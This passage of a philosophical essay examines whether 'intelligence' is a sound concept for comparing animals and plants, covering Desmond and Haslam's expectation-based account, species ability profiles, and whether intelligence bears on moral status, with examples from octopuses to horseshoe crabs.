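Desmond and Haslam go further than Byrne and argue that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations. In their account, our ancestors lived longer if they noticed which companions could solve problems such as escaping from leopards, because they could then copy, befriend or watch out for those companions. As a result, we are quick to notice when someone achieves more than we expected, and we call this intelligence. We react in the same way when an animal surprises us.

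Desmond and Haslam give the example of the California ground squirrel, which chews discarded rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur to disguise its scent. This looks clever, but the same squirrel looks stupid when it freezes in front of a car. They point out that both are fixed habits that usually keep squirrels alive, and that freezing helps because many predators notice movement. They conclude that the difference in intelligence comes from how we judge the two behaviours. They also observe that once we can explain a behaviour, we often stop calling it intelligent, as many people did with chess after computers mastered it.

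They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which appears only to someone with the sun low behind her and water droplets in front, and whose colours people divide up in different ways. But a rainbow depends on where the observer stands, not on what she expects to see. Two people standing side by side will photograph almost the same rainbow, and a physicist can calculate its angle in advance.

Surprise is also a poor guide to when people call something intelligent. Nobody is surprised when a chess champion finds a winning move, but we still think she is intelligent. People are surprised when a coin lands heads ten times in a row, but they don't think the coin is intelligent.

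People often stop calling something intelligent because they have learned how narrow its ability is, which is a better reason than no longer being surprised by it. The program that beat the world chess champion, for example, could not even play draughts. Army ants keep together by following one another's scent, which looks like good coordination, but a group that has lost the main trail walks in a circle, sometimes until the ants die.

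Desmond and Haslam's example of *Portia*, a spider that takes long detours to reach its prey, counts against them. They rightly say that when we discovered its route-planning, we learned about our own expectations and changed nothing about what the spiders had been doing. But this means the spiders were already planning routes before anyone was surprised by it.

Their argument works better against the idea that intelligence is one thing. Like Bräuer and colleagues, they warn against expecting abilities to occur together in other species as they do in people. A sea otter's skill with tools, for example, is no reason to think it can count or recognise its reflection.

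### Feet and fish

Many units of length, such as the foot and the cubit (the distance from the elbow to the fingertips), were based on the human body. Their origin doesn't bias comparisons between animals, because a whale is longer than a crab in feet, cubits or metres. When comparing intelligence, however, changing the puzzle can change which of two animals does better.

"Fish" is a closer comparison. Zoologists narrowed the everyday word to exclude whales, but later discovered that a lungfish is more closely related to a human than to a salmon, so no group based strictly on ancestry can include all fish and exclude humans. People interested in ancestry now use other groupings, while everyone else, including biologists who study how animals swim, still uses the word "fish".

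Byrne is probably right that "intelligence" gets its meaning from the human case, since a person who had never applied the word to humans wouldn't know what to look for in a crow. Starting from humans becomes a bias when we keep features of the human case that have nothing to do with the ability, such as hands, eyesight or an interest in mirrors. Byrne himself allows that another species could surpass us in one of the relevant abilities. A nutcracker can outscore a person at remembering hiding places, even on a standard that began with humans. Chollet openly accepts a human frame of reference, so it is at least easy to see which features he has kept.

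### Profiles and separate words

Researchers could describe each species by a profile of separate scores for abilities such as spatial memory, self-control, learning from others and planning, instead of ranking all animals on one scale. Byrne notes that biologists have long disagreed about whether animals have one general intelligence or a set of specialised skills. People who sort animals into clever and stupid tend to assume a general intelligence. The idea of specialised skills fits better with how biologists study bodies, by looking for the function of each adaptation.

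Profiles still allow some rankings. If one species is at least as good as another at everything on the list, and better at something, we can rank it higher without deciding how much each ability matters. Otherwise the two have no overall order. If abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, one of any two species would be ahead on every ability half the time with a list of two abilities, one time in 16 with five, and one time in 512 with ten. Clear rankings would be more common if abilities tended to occur together, as they did in the Australian magpies.

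A profile also reduces the problem of double counting, as with the crow that feeds in both a wood and a car park. If two abilities on the list always go together, the extra entry doesn't change which species is ahead on every ability. A biologist still has to decide what goes on the list, and could easily forget an ability that humans lack, such as sensing electric fields. Anyone can add the missing ability later without reweighting the others.

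Desmond and Haslam consider saying that each species has its own intelligence, but think the phrase has too many unwanted associations. They would rather study how each species came to do what it does. They also regard every living species as our equal in "the success game" simply because it still exists, but they do not conclude that all species are equally intelligent.

Another possibility is to keep "intelligence" for something close to problem-solving and use other words for the rest. Horseshoe crabs would then have great persistence, tardigrades would have adaptive behaviour that helps them survive drought, and humans would have cumulative culture. It would be consistent to say that the crabs have lasted longest and that humans solve the most kinds of problem, because persistence and problem-solving would be treated as separate traits.

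Some people will feel that using separate words reserves the most flattering one, "intelligence", for humans and a few other clever animals. They could argue that persistence deserves admiration too, which doesn't require redefining the word. That claim is also less startling than calling bacteria intelligent, because hardly anyone would dispute that bacteria have lasted longer than people.

### Intelligence and moral status

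Calling plants intelligent can have practical consequences. Trewavas hopes it will help to conserve them, and writes that the idea also contributed to Swiss law on respect for plants and their dignity. His work can't be the source of the dignity principle, because Swiss voters added a clause on the dignity of living beings to their constitution in 1992, seven years before he published his first article on how plants learn, though his work may have influenced later discussion of what the principle means for plants. In 2008 a federal ethics committee agreed that people should not harm plants arbitrarily, for example by knocking the heads off wild flowers.

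A being has moral status if we owe it consideration for its own sake, and not just because it is useful or beautiful. Intelligence seems neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A newborn baby can't solve a puzzle that a crow finds easy, but hurting the baby is plainly wrong. A chess program solves very hard problems, though few people think that switching it off wrongs it.

Peter Singer, a philosopher known for defending animals, holds that a being matters morally because it can suffer and have preferences, whatever its species. Desmond and Ramsey note that he would still usually save a healthy adult human before a healthy animal if he could save only one. Mental abilities may therefore affect how much a being loses by dying, even if they don't decide whether its pain counts.

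Research on intelligence can also provide indirect evidence about suffering. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch recommended that the British government treat octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, partly because of how they learn, and Parliament included them in an animal welfare law the following year. But inferring that an animal feels from how it learns requires a separate argument. Klotz distinguishes general intelligence from consciousness, since a system might have one without the other.

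He also separates survival value from moral value. He writes that the evolutionary record shows what has happened, not what should happen. General intelligence makes understanding, beauty and moral reasoning possible, and these may be worth having even if it shortens a species' existence. Nor does a long history by itself give a lineage a moral claim on us. Smallpox infected people for many centuries, and almost nobody thought that was a reason not to eradicate it.

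Basing protection on intelligence is risky for the organisms campaigners want to protect. If we should respect peas because they learn by association, Markel's failure to find such learning would be a reason to respect them less. People who want to save a forest have stronger reasons, such as the animals that live there, the carbon it stores, or the value of the trees themselves.

The word's effect on how people behave is also doubtful. According to The Hinternet's *The Problem with "Animal Intelligence"*, people have often presumed that their inner lives are deeply akin to those of animals, but this has not generally led them to campaign for animal rights. Desmond and Haslam want to encourage conservation by the opposite route from Trewavas. They hope that if we stop using intelligence to judge a species' worth, we will feel more wonder at other forms of life and protect them. Neither they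 nor Trewavas shows that their way of talking has this effect.

Every year, companies catch hundreds of thousands of horseshoe crabs and drain some of their blood to test medicines for contamination. Most survive and go back into the sea, but some die. To decide whether this is wrong, we need to know whether the crabs suffer, how many die, whether the population can replace them and whether a synthetic test would work as well. The British law doesn't cover horseshoe crabs because they are not true crabs. Calling them intelligent because their lineage is 445 million years old would not answer any of these questions.
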